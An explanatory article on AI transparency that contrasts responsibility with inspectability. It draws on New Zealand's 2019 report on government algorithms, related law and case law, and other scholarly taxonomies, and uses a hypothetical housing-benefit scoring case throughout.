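# Responsibility and inspectability as two aims of AI transparency

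## Two questions asked of an AI system: who answers for it, and how it works

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means openness about what an AI system does, how it works, where it came from and who is responsible for it. Companies, governments and researchers all call for transparency, but some want to know who must answer for the harm a system does, while others want to know how the system works inside. The New Zealand taxonomy of 2019 names these aims responsibility and inspectability, but people ordinarily use "transparency" for both.

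Suppose a woman who has lost her job applies for a housing benefit that she qualifies for. The agency uses software bought from a private supplier to give every application a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how likely it is that the applicant does not qualify, and staff refuse any application that scores above 70. Hers scores 74, so a clerk signs a refusal letter, which mentions an automated assessment and gives no other reason.

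The applicant may ask who must put this right and pay her the rent money she has missed. She may also ask how the software arrived at 74, how often it turns away people who qualify, and whether it does so more often to people like her. She may want to know whether she can see any of this or whether the supplier will call it a trade secret. A tribunal could settle the rent question using the benefit rules and her bank statements. Only someone with the software and the skill to analyse it could explain the 74, and the error rate can only be calculated from the records of many other applicants.

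Lists of questions for public bodies do not always cover all of this. In a news release from the University of Otago (2018), the computer scientist Alistair Knott proposed a standard set of questions about algorithms in the New Zealand government: how accurate the decisions are, whether there is evidence of bias relating to particular social groups, whether the system can explain its decisions, and whether the staff who rely on it are trained to use it. The woman would learn a lot about the score and its errors from good answers, but not who owes her the rent.

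### Written rules and learned models

How hard it is to explain the 74 depends on the kind of software that produced it. Programmers could have written the agency's test by hand: refuse if monthly income exceeds 2,000, if savings exceed 10,000, or if the applicant has lived in the district for less than a year. Anyone who can read these rules can find the one that disqualified her and compare it with the law. If there is a mistake, it can be found in a specific line and usually traced to the person who wrote it.

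A predictive model is built differently. It estimates something unknown (whether an applicant qualifies) from things that are known (her income, address and work history), but nobody writes down how they are connected. Instead, the developers collect past cases, say 50,000 old applications and the decision on each, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit those decisions as closely as possible. This is called training. The agency then applies the resulting formula to new applicants. The formula can repeat old mistakes. If clerks wrongly refused people because of gaps in their work history, a model that fits those decisions well will also estimate that such people don't qualify.

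A learned model can still be readable. A simple one might start every applicant at 30 points, then add 20 for a gap in work of more than six months, 16 for a third address in two years and 8 for a missing document. The woman would score 74, and she could see that without the changes of address she would have scored 58 and received the benefit. But readers may be unable to follow a hand-written program with hundreds of interacting rules.

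Neural networks are much harder to inspect. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total (a common one replaces any negative total with zero). It then passes the result to units in the next layer. Training starts from random weights. For each past case, the training procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times.

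A small network of this kind, with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output, has 12,301 adjustable numbers, including a constant for each unit. Its makers can print them all and redo the arithmetic that turned the woman's details into 74. But no single step shows how the gap in her work history affected the score, because that fact enters all 100 units of the first layer and is combined there with the other 19 inputs. The makers wrote the training procedure and know it exactly, but they did not write the formula it produced.

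Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, contain up to trillions of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a language model's internal state as lists of raw numbers, "opaque to a human reader". Their team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool to translate those lists into sentences and found the translations useful in checking a model before release. The tool's training did not directly reward faithful translations, so the researchers checked its output by other methods.

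Researchers disagree about how opaque AI systems are. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, argues that people who study modern neural networks can now understand most of their individual units. In a preliminary audit of one language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main job and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, counting a unit's positive and negative responses separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the essay's view, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, a figure that *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats from MIT Technology Review.

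Figures as far apart as 90% and 0.01% probably measure different things. Researchers can know what most of a network's parts respond to without knowing how those parts jointly produce an output. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a network's mechanisms and now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. If the benefit agency's model were a large network, its makers might be able to tell the woman something true about it, but they could not show her the line that flagged her.

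### What the terms mean, and how the answers come apart

Accountability, the broadest of the terms, is a general readiness to answer requests for information and to justify one's actions. An agency that publishes its error rates and sends officials to explain them to parliament is accountable in this sense even when nothing has gone wrong.

Responsibility concerns a particular harm. A person or body is responsible if it is morally to blame for the harm or legally liable for it, meaning that it has a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Blame and liability can fall on different parties. A manager who knew that the software misjudged people with gaps in their work histories, and kept quiet, deserves blame, though the law may give the woman no claim against that manager. The agency may owe her the arrears even if nobody there is to blame.

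Inspectability means being able to examine how a system works and where it came from, including who built it, who bought it, for what purpose and on what terms. It is distinct from evidence of effects, which consists of measurements of what a system does to people, such as error rates by group or the results of an experiment. An investigator can often collect this evidence without seeing inside the system. For example, an outside audit tests a system only through its inputs and outputs. An auditor could submit a hundred pairs of made-up applications, identical except for a gap in employment, and compare the scores.

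Suppose the woman appeals. The tribunal checks her income and lease, finds that she qualifies, and orders the agency to pay. She now knows who must correct the decision, but nobody has examined the software, which may score her neighbour the same way next month.

Or suppose she loses her appeal on a technicality, but the supplier publishes all the code, weights and training data. An expert reruns her application and gets 74 again. The agency can still blame the supplier for training the model badly, the supplier can blame the agency for choosing 70 as the limit, and both can blame the clerk who signed the letter. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, call the relation between transparency and accountability "far from simple" for similar reasons. They argue that publishing training data does not in itself create any means of holding someone to account, and that knowing about a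 harm may be of little use where existing legal protections do not cover it.

The two questions are not completely separate, though. Aula and Erkkilä also note that public bodies often depend on private technology whose details the developers treat as business secrets, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for mistakes. How much inspection is needed to establish responsibility depends largely on the legal rule. If the woman's lawyer has to prove that the supplier was careless, her claim may fail because the system can't be inspected, but this matters much less if the law makes the agency pay for any wrongful refusal, whatever its cause.

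Evidence of an AI system's effects can exist even when it is unclear who answers for the system and how it works. If a researcher followed 10,000 applicants who qualified and found that the agency had refused 3% of those with steady work histories and 9% of those with gaps, that would be a strong reason to change or suspend the software. It would not explain the difference or establish that the woman was refused because of the gap in her own work history.

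Larsson and Heintz (2020) observe in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* that unfair outcomes tend to arise from how the data and the algorithm interact during learning, and that reviewing the code is very unlikely to reveal them. An inspector with full access to the supplier's files could therefore miss what the researcher found with a table of outcomes.

The supplier may have a clear explanation of a person's score that the contract forbids the agency to release. Even if the agency could release it, the explanation might not help the person much. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), a study of AI in public life, describes transparency as meaningful when it is technically possible, connects with people's lives and supports the possibility of action. A printout of 12,301 weights would mean nothing to the person scored. They could understand a plain letter of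 explanation, but they couldn't use it to appeal if it arrived after the deadline.

### One word for many demands

Guidelines on AI ethics multiplied in the second half of the 2010s, and the word "transparency" spread with them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed 84 such documents from around the world, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came next with 68, and responsibility appeared in 60.

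The guidelines agreed less than one might expect from the count. Many of them asked developers and users of AI to disclose more, but they differed widely on what to disclose: the fact that AI is in use, the source code, the use of data, the evidence for using AI at all, the system's limitations, the laws that apply, who is responsible, how much money is invested in AI, or the possible impact. Jobin and colleagues cite seven guidelines for limitations, three for source code, and one each for responsibility and possible impact, although these last two are closest to what the refused applicant would probably ask first.

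The survey grouped responsibility with accountability and liability under one heading. Here too, the guidelines seldom defined their terms, and they variously held developers, designers, institutions or industry responsible. Some also differed on whether an AI system itself could be held accountable in the way a human is. The preferred remedies varied by source, with calls for audits coming mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and proposals for technical solutions mostly from private companies.

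Part of the appeal of the word "transparency" may lie in its imagery. Larsson and Heintz trace it to a common metaphor in which seeing is knowing, so transparency sounds good even before anyone has specified what there is to see or who should look.

The 2019 survey predates both the public chatbots and the European Union's AI Act, and the terminology has not settled since. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) defines transparency narrowly, as how accessible and understandable a system's internal mechanisms and decision processes are to people without a technical background. It also quotes the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the benefit case, the user in that sense is the agency, and the woman is the person it uses the system on.

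*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, treats transparency much more broadly. It expects an organisation to communicate a system's purpose and its possible effects on individuals and groups, and to explain decisions well enough for someone to contest them. An agency could meet the 2025 definition with a readable account of its model and still fall short of the framework if it did not disclose whom the model tends to harm.

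Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), 94 people who build such systems or products on top of them, and 56 people who work on AI policy. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all privacy and reliable systems, but differed on what mattered most to them in using AI. Builders were more likely than ordinary users to prioritize understanding how a system works, and ordinary users cared more than either other group about whether they could trust the output to be true.

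The groups differed more sharply in their satisfaction with current practice. Among ordinary users, 28% said it reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. The team recruited respondents through an online research platform and personal contacts, so these percentages may not hold for the public.

The questionnaire shows how broad the term "transparency" has become. Its 13 features of transparency ranged from citations of sources to independent audits and means of recourse. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available for the tool they used. In a focus group of ordinary users, one participant asked where personal data goes, where companies store it and what they use it for, then immediately added, "Who is going to hold them responsible?"

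## The New Zealand taxonomy of 2019

The separate branches for responsibility and inspectability come from *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019). In it, Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues examined the predictive models that New Zealand's government departments use and asked how the law should control them. The criminal justice system had already relied on one of these models, the reoffending score RoC*RoI, for two decades. The five authors thought that commercial AI needed regulation at least as urgently, but they expected that a small country could regulate its own departments' use of AI long before governments agreed on rules for Google and Facebook.

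Later works sometimes cite the report as Gavaghan et al. (2020), although it came out in May 2019 and has a 2019 copyright date. The later year may come from confusion with *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, which library catalogues list under 2020 and which the same five authors wrote with John Danaher and Merel Noorman.

### A tree with three branches

At its broadest, the authors write, transparency means accountability. They have a civic idea in mind: citizens expect their representatives to act in the public interest, and a government that has to answer questions is less tempted to become self-serving or corrupt. They find this sense "abstract and aspirational", so they follow it in three more specific directions and draw the result as a tree. With the examples from their text, it looks like this:

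- Accountability: elected representatives are open about what they do and commit themselves to the public interest.
  - Responsibility
    - Moral: someone is to blame.
    - Legal: Mary was negligent and must pay Amanda $6,000.
  - Inspectability
    - Process: who developed an algorithm and for what purpose, who commissioned it, and on what terms the agency acquired it.
    - Technical (general or particular): how an algorithm works, what data its developers trained it on, and by what logic it proceeds.
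      - Explainability: whether the algorithm is a decision tree or a regression, or why it decided one matter as it did.
        - Intelligibility: whether anyone can comprehend the explanation.
  - Accessibility: intellectual property rights prevent the disclosure of code or training data.

Technical questions can come before any decision or after one. Beforehand, an agency choosing between two products can ask what kind of algorithm each one uses. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, while a regression adds up weighted factors, and a specialist who knows the type can predict a good deal about how the product will behave. After a decision, people want to know why the algorithm treated a particular case as it did. The woman whom the agency refused a housing benefit is asking this second kind of question. The supplier could truthfully tell her that the software is a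 regression, but that would not explain her score of 74.

Accessibility is a separate branch because an algorithm that a specialist could easily explain may still be opaque to everyone outside the company. The obstacle in that case is economic, legal or political. The paper mentions code and training data, but a supplier can keep a purchase contract confidential just as easily, so a lack of access can block questions about origin as well as workings.

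Gavaghan and colleagues also distinguish responsibility from inspectability by timing. Responsibility means correcting a past harm, and once that is done the matter is settled, so after Mary has paid, Amanda has no further claim. It need not involve the public interest, since only the two of them are affected. Inspectability concerns how a tool works, a question that stays open for as long as an agency uses the tool. That question may need a new answer even when the software has not changed, because an agency can put an old algorithm to a new use. Gavaghan and colleagues therefore want scrutiny of new uses as well as new algorithms.

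This contrast fits a court's judgment better than it fits a rule of liability. In discussing self-driving cars, the authors consider making software developers pay for any harm, even if they were not careless. They warn that developers would pass the cost of insurance on to buyers, and that the rule might discourage innovation. If so, the rule would change what companies do before anyone is hurt. A judgment between Mary and Amanda is retrospective, but people who know such judgments are possible may take more care.

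### Effects, workings and the question of who bought the software

In the taxonomy, responsibility covers blame and liability for harm, while inspectability covers a system's internal workings and where the system came from. People often summarize responsibility as concerning a system's effects and inspectability as concerning its internal workings, which is roughly right about inspectability but misleading about responsibility. A harm is an effect, and a claimant has to show that it happened, but she doesn't need to know about the system's other effects. Amanda, for example, can bring a claim against Mary without knowing how many other people Mary has injured.

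The tree has no branch for a system's error rate, as becomes clear when the applicant's questions are sorted by their place in it.

| Question | Place in the 2019 taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Who must pay the missed rent? | Responsibility, legal |
| Did anyone behave badly? | Responsibility, moral |
| Who commissioned the software, and on what terms? | Inspectability, process |
| What kind of model is it? | Inspectability, technical, general |
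| Why did it score her at 74? | Inspectability, technical, particular |
| Can she follow the explanation? | Intelligibility |
| May the supplier keep the code secret? | Accessibility |
| How often does it turn away people who qualify? | None |

The paper puts accuracy first in its list of concerns, ahead of transparency, and calls for independent and public oversight of accuracy. It treats bias separately and points out that "fairness" has several definitions, which a system may be unable to satisfy at the same time. For example, the agency's software might make as many mistakes about men as about women, while a score of 74 means a higher chance of being ineligible for one sex than for the other.

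Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not ensure equal treatment, because other facts about a person, such as a postcode, can stand in for it. Gavaghan and colleagues therefore want continuing checks on how algorithms affect people. They doubt that the people affected can carry out these checks, because a person with one refusal letter lacks the "wide-angle" view of a whole population. Someone else needs to gather the evidence of effects.

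The question of who commissioned the software is harder to place in the taxonomy. It belongs to inspectability, as part of process transparency, but a claimant often needs the answer to find out who is responsible. If a self-driving car crashes because someone assembled a mechanical part carelessly, under ordinary law the injured person can turn to the manufacturer. If the fault lies in software that learned its own way of driving, there may be no person who made the mistake. Product liability law generally makes manufacturers pay even for defects they could not have known about, but it applies to products, and the authors found it unclear whether software is a product or a service. A lawyer arguing the point would have to start from the purchase terms.

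The paper also raises the concern that people may take the blame for a system they could not control. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. The clerk who signed the benefit applicant's refusal could be such a person. To judge whether the clerk was at fault, a tribunal would want to know whether the agency allowed clerks to overrule a score and how many minutes it gave them for each case. These are facts about how the agency set up the system, so learning them doesn't require inspecting the model.

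One remedy the report discusses is to treat an algorithm as a legal person, as the law already treats companies and, in New Zealand, the Whanganui river. An insurance scheme would pay the damages. The report notes that an algorithm would presumably have to be registered, as a company is, so that a court could tell whether a later version was the same "person" or a new one. Assigning responsibility this way would therefore require a public record of where each system came from.

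New Zealand can also compensate injured people without settling responsibility, because its accident insurer, ACC, covers personal injuries regardless of fault. The authors think it should cover injuries caused by autonomous systems, or could be made to. A pedestrian injured by an autonomous car could then receive money without an inspection of the car's software or a finding against its maker. The scheme would not help the benefit applicant, whose loss is financial.

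### How much a machine should have to explain

Technical transparency worried policy specialists more than any other branch in 2019. Neither the developer nor the operator of a neural network knows in advance what computations it will use on an unfamiliar case. Judges and officials can give reasons for their decisions. If a machine can't, it is hard to see on what basis anyone could review its decisions.

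Gavaghan and colleagues reply that this comparison overrates people. They quote a proposal from the engineers' association IEEE that an explanation of an algorithm's decision should illuminate the cognitive processes behind it, which the reasons people give do not do. Someone who decides whether a borrower will repay, or whether a prisoner will reoffend, relies heavily on hunches and first impressions. They cite a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young applicant than for an unshaven one. The credit checker would probably give some other reason, and might sincerely believe it, because people are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing explanations afterwards.

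Nobody expects judges to describe what happened in their brains. The authors conclude that machines should not have to give an equivalent description either, and should offer explanations comparable to the ones people give each other. Such explanations usually refer to beliefs and desires. For example, Mary is staying in tonight because she wants to save money and believes the restaurant would cost her at least $100. For an official decision, the weight of each factor is probably the most useful thing to disclose.

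Computer scientists can often estimate these weights without understanding the whole network, by building a simpler model that imitates it for cases close to a particular one. For the benefit applicant, they might change her details slightly many times, record how the score moves, and fit a short formula to the results. The formula could show that the gap in her work history raised the score more than anything else. But it would be an approximation, and in some cases a poor one that sounded plausible without giving the real cause, which is the same defect the authors find in human reasons.

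Four of the five authors developed the argument in a journal article, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019). They review evidence of how opaque human decisions are and find that AI does not do much worse in some respects and does better in others. They suspect that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent a human decision-maker can be.

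Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. They give two arguments against holding algorithms and people to the same standard and describe two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet a higher one.

The dispute depends on whether the differences between a clerk and a model matter for this purpose. Even if both are equally opaque, an applicant can question a clerk in person, and on appeal she will meet another official with different hunches. The same model is used for every applicant in the country, so a hidden error will recur thousands of times. This is a reason to hold models to a higher standard. A model is also easier to test, because an investigator can rerun it with one fact changed as often as necessary, whereas a clerk who reads the same file twice will remember it. That advantage may be enough to justify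 a higher standard for models, even if human decisions are no better.

The report does not treat machines and people equally in every respect. It says that explanations of individual decisions should meet a human standard, but it also recommends that the public be able to inspect government algorithms "independently of commonsense explainability", and it proposes nothing similar for officials. Its argument against a double standard therefore applies only to the reasons that an agency owes to the person affected, and leaves room for much closer scrutiny of the algorithm.

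### The right to reasons in New Zealand law

Section 23 of New Zealand's Official Information Act 1982, which long predates the debate about AI, entitles a person affected by a public agency's decision to a written statement of the reasons. The statement must set out the agency's findings on the important facts and, with a few exceptions, refer to the information behind them. The right does not cover decisions by private companies. According to Gavaghan and colleagues, the United Kingdom and Australia recognise no general duty for public officials to give reasons.

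Courts and tribunals have gone some way towards requiring that the reasons and information people receive be understandable. In a 2003 case about the classification of publications, the High Court held that when a statute requires reasons, they must enable a reviewing body to "understand the process of thought whereby a conclusion was reached". In law, this process of thought means a line of reasoning that someone else can check, not a psychological history. Gavaghan and colleagues find the ruling somewhat reassuring for people who request reasons under the Official Information Act. In a 2018 Privacy Act case, a doctor who had applied for specialist surgical training asked for the information held about him. The college sent a score sheet full of codes, and he could not tell what the scores were out of or whether they were weighted. The tribunal ordered the college to provide the key. The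 case did not involve an algorithm, but the same reasoning would apply if an agency answered a request for reasons with a list of model weights.

The Office of the Ombudsman investigates complaints about public administration. In *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026), a letter to a member of the public, one of its advisers explains what the Official Information Act requires when AI makes a decision or helps with one. If a human decided with the help of AI, the agency will probably have to disclose that it used AI, what the system does and what part it played. If the system decided by itself, the agency must give the actual reasons, the findings of fact and a reference to the information the system considered. Under section 22, people can also ask for the internal rules that guide decisions about them, which may include an agency's instructions to an AI system.

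The agency must give the reasons it had at the time, not better ones it found later. If the clerks in the benefit office refuse everyone who scores above 70, the real reason is the score, and a letter that gives a missing document as the reason would not comply. Agencies therefore have to keep records while the software is running. This standard is stricter than it looks if people are as bad at knowing their own reasons as the 2019 report maintains, because an agency cannot log a clerk's first impression of an applicant the way it can log every input to a model.

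According to the letter, an agency that cannot explain its actions to the Ombudsman's satisfaction also risks a finding that its decision was unsound. The Ombudsman can compel even people bound by confidentiality to produce documents, a power that a single applicant facing a supplier's trade secrets does not have.

### What the authors recommended

Gavaghan and colleagues thought individual rights would not be enough, because people affected by an algorithm often lack the knowledge or money to challenge it and may not know that one was used. They proposed an independent regulator that would write guidelines, keep a register of the algorithms used in government, publish an annual report and monitor the algorithms' effects. They left its exact form open because there were few regulators abroad to learn from, and all were new.

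To keep algorithms open to inspection, they recommended that agencies either build their own or buy them on terms that let the public see the details. As far as they knew, secrecy was not yet a problem in New Zealand, because those in use came from the agencies' own staff or from local firms willing to publish how the algorithms worked. Where a model was too complex to understand directly, they recommended that the agency add an explanation system designed to give reasons ordinary people can follow.

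They were more cautious about requiring a human to approve each decision. Such a guarantee can become a "regulatory placebo", since people tend to stop checking a tool that is usually right, and human involvement can even make an accurate system worse. When Parliament gives an official the power to decide something, the official must decide it, so one who rubber-stamps the software's recommendations may be handing over that power unlawfully. A named official can therefore appear responsible for a decision on which nobody has exercised any judgment.

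### New Zealand since 2019

The government's main response was the Algorithm Charter, a set of promises about how agencies use algorithms. Inland Revenue's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* records that the tax department adopted the charter in July 2020. Its six commitments cover transparency, partnership with Māori, attention to the people affected, data quality, privacy and human rights, and human oversight. Under the last, an agency names a contact person and offers a way to appeal against decisions that an algorithm has influenced.

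*Lessons learned one year on*, the consultancy Taylor Fry's summary of the charter's official review, counts 27 signatories, more than half of the country's government agencies. But the law firm Buddle Findlay points out in *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms* that joining is voluntary, that agencies decide for themselves which of their algorithms the commitments apply to, and that the government set up no authority to check whether they comply.

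Public information about the algorithms has remained scarce. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, an essay on government guidance, reports that a December 2025 search of every signatory's website found only one agency-wide list of algorithms, from the Ministry of Justice. No agency had published a completed algorithm impact assessment, although the government had released a toolkit for them two years earlier. Canada requires such assessments to be published. The essay also notes that people have recommended a government-wide register since the 2019 report, and that officials have now promised one by 2027.

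The New Zealand Government's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* describes a central hub, including AI registries, through which agencies can share resources with one another. The public may not be able to read these registries. If only officials can, the registries would help them avoid buying the same tool twice, but a benefit applicant could not find out which tool had scored her.

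Agencies are using far more AI. The New Zealand Government's *Cross-agency AI survey* (2025) counted 272 uses in 70 organisations, up from 108 in 37 organisations in the previous survey. In 2026 the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 545 in 59 organisations, which raised the average per organisation from about four to about nine in a year. Of the 545, 167 were in operation, three times as many as in the previous survey. Most of the uses were meant to help government employees, though more than half also supported public services directly or indirectly. These surveys measure how widely agencies have adopted AI, but the 2019 report called for monitoring its effects, which would have to show how often the systems are wrong and about whom.

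A trial at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, one of the charter's signatories, illustrates the worry about human approval. Pennington (2026) reports in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that in March 2026 seven people used Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. The drafts contained invented material, yet most of the staff who reviewed them accepted the first version or made only small edits. The assessment of the trial acknowledged that this increased the risk of errors, but described the human review as robust and recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within two years. The ministry says the recommendations are not its own and has not said whether it accepts them.

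In the same month, after almost 90 submissions from staff and their union, the ministry stopped work on its AI policy and decided to manage AI through its existing oversight of technology. It did not tell the staff. The papers became public through an Official Information Act request, which the ministry took more than 100 working days to answer, five times as long as it should have. By then it had begun testing more autonomous AI agents on the same correspondence.

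The courts have been clearer about who is responsible for automated systems. In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his criminal convictions. The software had overwritten the date of every conviction in the report with the date of the sentence. The ministry called the underlying fault complex and technical, and sent him a new report without the column for conviction dates. The High Court held that it could not review the matter in any event, because producing the report was "essentially mechanical" and involved no decision.

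The Court of Appeal of New Zealand, in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), disagreed. The judges reasoned that the ministry adopted, managed and operated the system, and that producing the reports was an exercise of government power which must be open to review. They thought the ministry had "ultimate responsibility for its accuracy". They dismissed the appeal because the known errors had been corrected, and left the question of how far such a review can go for a later case. In July, the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused Yorston leave to appeal (*Yorston v Attorney-General*, 2026).

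The judges could identify the responsible body without knowing why the software had failed. A second kind of report from the same system had also contained an error, an offence date that was wrong by two years. Courts rely on those reports every day in sentencing. The Court of Appeal called the cause of these errors the "more pressing issue" in the case. The government's lawyer could not explain the cause, because the appeal had not been about it, and the court did not pursue it. The judgment therefore advanced responsibility much more than inspectability.

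In *Automation under review*, the law firm Simpson Grierson notes that the case concerned ordinary case-management software, but expects the reasoning to matter for AI as well. The firm predicts that future claimants will focus less on single outputs and more on how agencies design, test and monitor their systems. If so, lawsuits about responsibility could become a way to force agencies to open those systems to inspection.

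Opinions differ on whether New Zealand needs new rules. Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, argue that existing laws on good government already enforce best practice in the design of government AI. They see the main opportunity in streamlining the guidance that turns those laws into instructions for agencies, and propose a single national manual. In 2019, Knott and four co-authors had recommended a regulator.

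In April, the Law Commission (2026), an independent body that advises the government on law reform, announced a review of automated decision-making. It pointed to a wider gap, observing that New Zealand had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use such systems lawfully and consistently. The review covers software that decides alone and software that only advises a human, including scores like the benefit applicant's. It will examine how the Official Information Act applies and whether automated decisions need their own legal framework. The Law Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by the middle of 2028, after which the government will decide whether to act on its advice.

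## How other taxonomies draw the line, and an objection to it

Gavaghan and colleagues put responsibility in its own branch, separate from the examination of a system's workings and origins. Several other taxonomies of transparency have no such branch, and one uses "inspectability" to mean something else. Some writers sort information about an AI system by topic, and others by who receives it.

### Sorting by subject

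Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, distinguishes "outward" from "functional" transparency. Outward transparency concerns the relationship between a system and the people around it, such as its developers, its users and the journalists who write about it. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings.

Walmsley, a philosopher, describes three forms of outward transparency. A company can be open about the values and commercial motives behind a system. It can describe honestly what the system can and cannot do, including how accurate it is. It can also tell people they are dealing with a machine. The airline Aer Lingus, by contrast, used a chatbot to answer customers' messages on Twitter and disclosed this only when asked.

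Walmsley thinks that honesty is enough to achieve all three, but this seems too optimistic for accuracy. An agency that has never checked what happened to the people it refused doesn't know its own error rate, so it would have to carry out a study before it could honestly report one.

Functional transparency is harder to achieve, and Walmsley divides it into general and particular explanations, much as the New Zealand paper divides technical transparency. The two can overlap. If the benefit applicant knew the general formula, she could work out her score of 74 from her own details. But the agency might be able to explain her score without understanding the whole model, for example if two of her answers were extreme.

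Bias can occur at the same two levels. Walmsley points out that a bias against a whole group is easier to detect than a biased decision about one person. Anyone with the figures can compare how a system treats different groups, but an agency can usually find a plausible reason for a single refusal.

Walmsley also gives reasons for not demanding full functional transparency. Job applicants who knew that a screening program favoured certain universities could add "Oxford" or "Cambridge" to their CVs in white text that only the software would read. Organisations also often use machine learning because they do not know in advance which facts matter, so they might gain nothing from it if they had to explain everything. This second argument is weaker for decisions about benefits, where the law already lists the facts that matter.

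Philosophers of mind and technology use "transparent" in almost the opposite sense, to describe a tool that a person sees through to the task. A practised carpenter, for example, attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart call this transparency-in-use. They contrast it with reflective transparency, which means seeing into a system, and class all of Walmsley's varieties as reflective.

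Their scheme divides reflective transparency into three parts. Information transparency means disclosing facts such as the kind of algorithm and the training data, so that people can judge whether a system is fair, safe or lawful. Material transparency concerns the hardware, the energy it uses and the conditions under which people make it. Transformational transparency concerns changes in users that they may not notice. Constant use of satellite navigation, for instance, can affect people's ability to find their own way.

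Showing people how a system works can make it harder for them to use it without thinking about it. A driver needs a navigation app that isn't distracting, but when planning the journey may want to know why the app recommends one route over another. Andrada and colleagues think one app can meet both needs if it offers the details only when they pose no danger.

Timing may not solve the problem in an office, because the software has become transparent in use for a clerk who approves the benefit agency's scores without checking them.

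### Challenging a decision without an explanation

The European Union's data protection regulation states that people subject to an automated decision should be able to obtain an explanation of it and to challenge it. Walmsley argues that a person can challenge a decision without an explanation, because they can show that it is wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it. He tentatively proposes contestability, the possibility of challenging a system's output, as a fallback where functional transparency cannot be achieved.

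He describes three ways to provide it. The simplest is human review, in which an official treats the output as one piece of evidence among others and hears from the affected person. Developers can also ask people during testing whether the outputs seem accurate and fair, and change the system accordingly. Finally, systems that learn from rewards could treat a successful challenge as a sign of error, much as a music service learns from the songs a listener rejects. Walmsley admits that this comparison is limited, because a music service and its listener both want good recommendations, while a state that sentences a defendant has very different goals from the defendant.

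Contestability would serve the benefit applicant fairly well, because she can appeal to the fact that she meets the conditions. A prediction is much harder to contest. Someone whom a model rates as likely to default on a loan cannot prove that they will repay it, so they have to challenge the data or the method, which requires some access to them.

Challenges also do nothing to correct wrong decisions that nobody challenges. If applicants with gaps in their work history seldom challenge refusals, a system that learns from challenges will count most of their wrongful refusals as correct. An outside audit could find the pattern, but a complaints procedure might miss it for years.

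Somebody also has to receive the challenge and have the power to change the result. Under the European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines, which Walmsley quotes, "the entity accountable for the decision must be identifiable". Contestability can therefore replace an explanation of how a system works, but only if people know who must answer for the decision.

Walmsley notes that a law requiring human review would, for the time being, make the reviewer responsible for the decision, even if nobody could explain the system's recommendation. He counts this in favour of the proposal. But it would be a poor result for a clerk with no training and two minutes per case, who could easily become the "moral crumple zone" that the New Zealand authors warned about.

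### Sorting by who receives the information

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) separates internal control from public transparency, because public bodies may know much about their systems that the public never learns. Under internal control, an organisation keeps track of its own system by documenting and testing it, recording events, measuring errors, training staff and preparing for failures. Public transparency means communicating information to citizens, who have a right to it.

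Identifying the responsible party is a separate matter in this scheme. For Loi and Spielkamp, someone is accountable when they are responsible for an action, have to give reasons for it to someone entitled to ask, and can face a sanction. They argue that internal control is necessary for establishing who is responsible and for what, but not sufficient for accountability. An agency could keep perfect files and still be unaccountable if no outsider had the right to see them.

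The outsider could be an auditor rather than the general public. A law could entitle auditors to ask an agency specific questions and receive truthful answers, and leave penalties to the courts, much as the law already does with company accounts. Loi and Spielkamp add that auditors may share the blame when something goes wrong, so the law must also define their liabilities. Loi and Spielkamp reviewed 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector, including New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, and found little awareness of what entitles an auditor, or the public, to answers.

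Loi and Spielkamp also consider whether good results could make public transparency unnecessary. Suppose a company supplies a government with decision software, and its chief executive has better principles than the ministers. She has her principles built into the software without telling them, and the community is better off. They call this a benign technocracy. On the democratic theory they discuss, citizens are entitled to hold the government to account even if the software has good effects and accountability would not improve the outcome.

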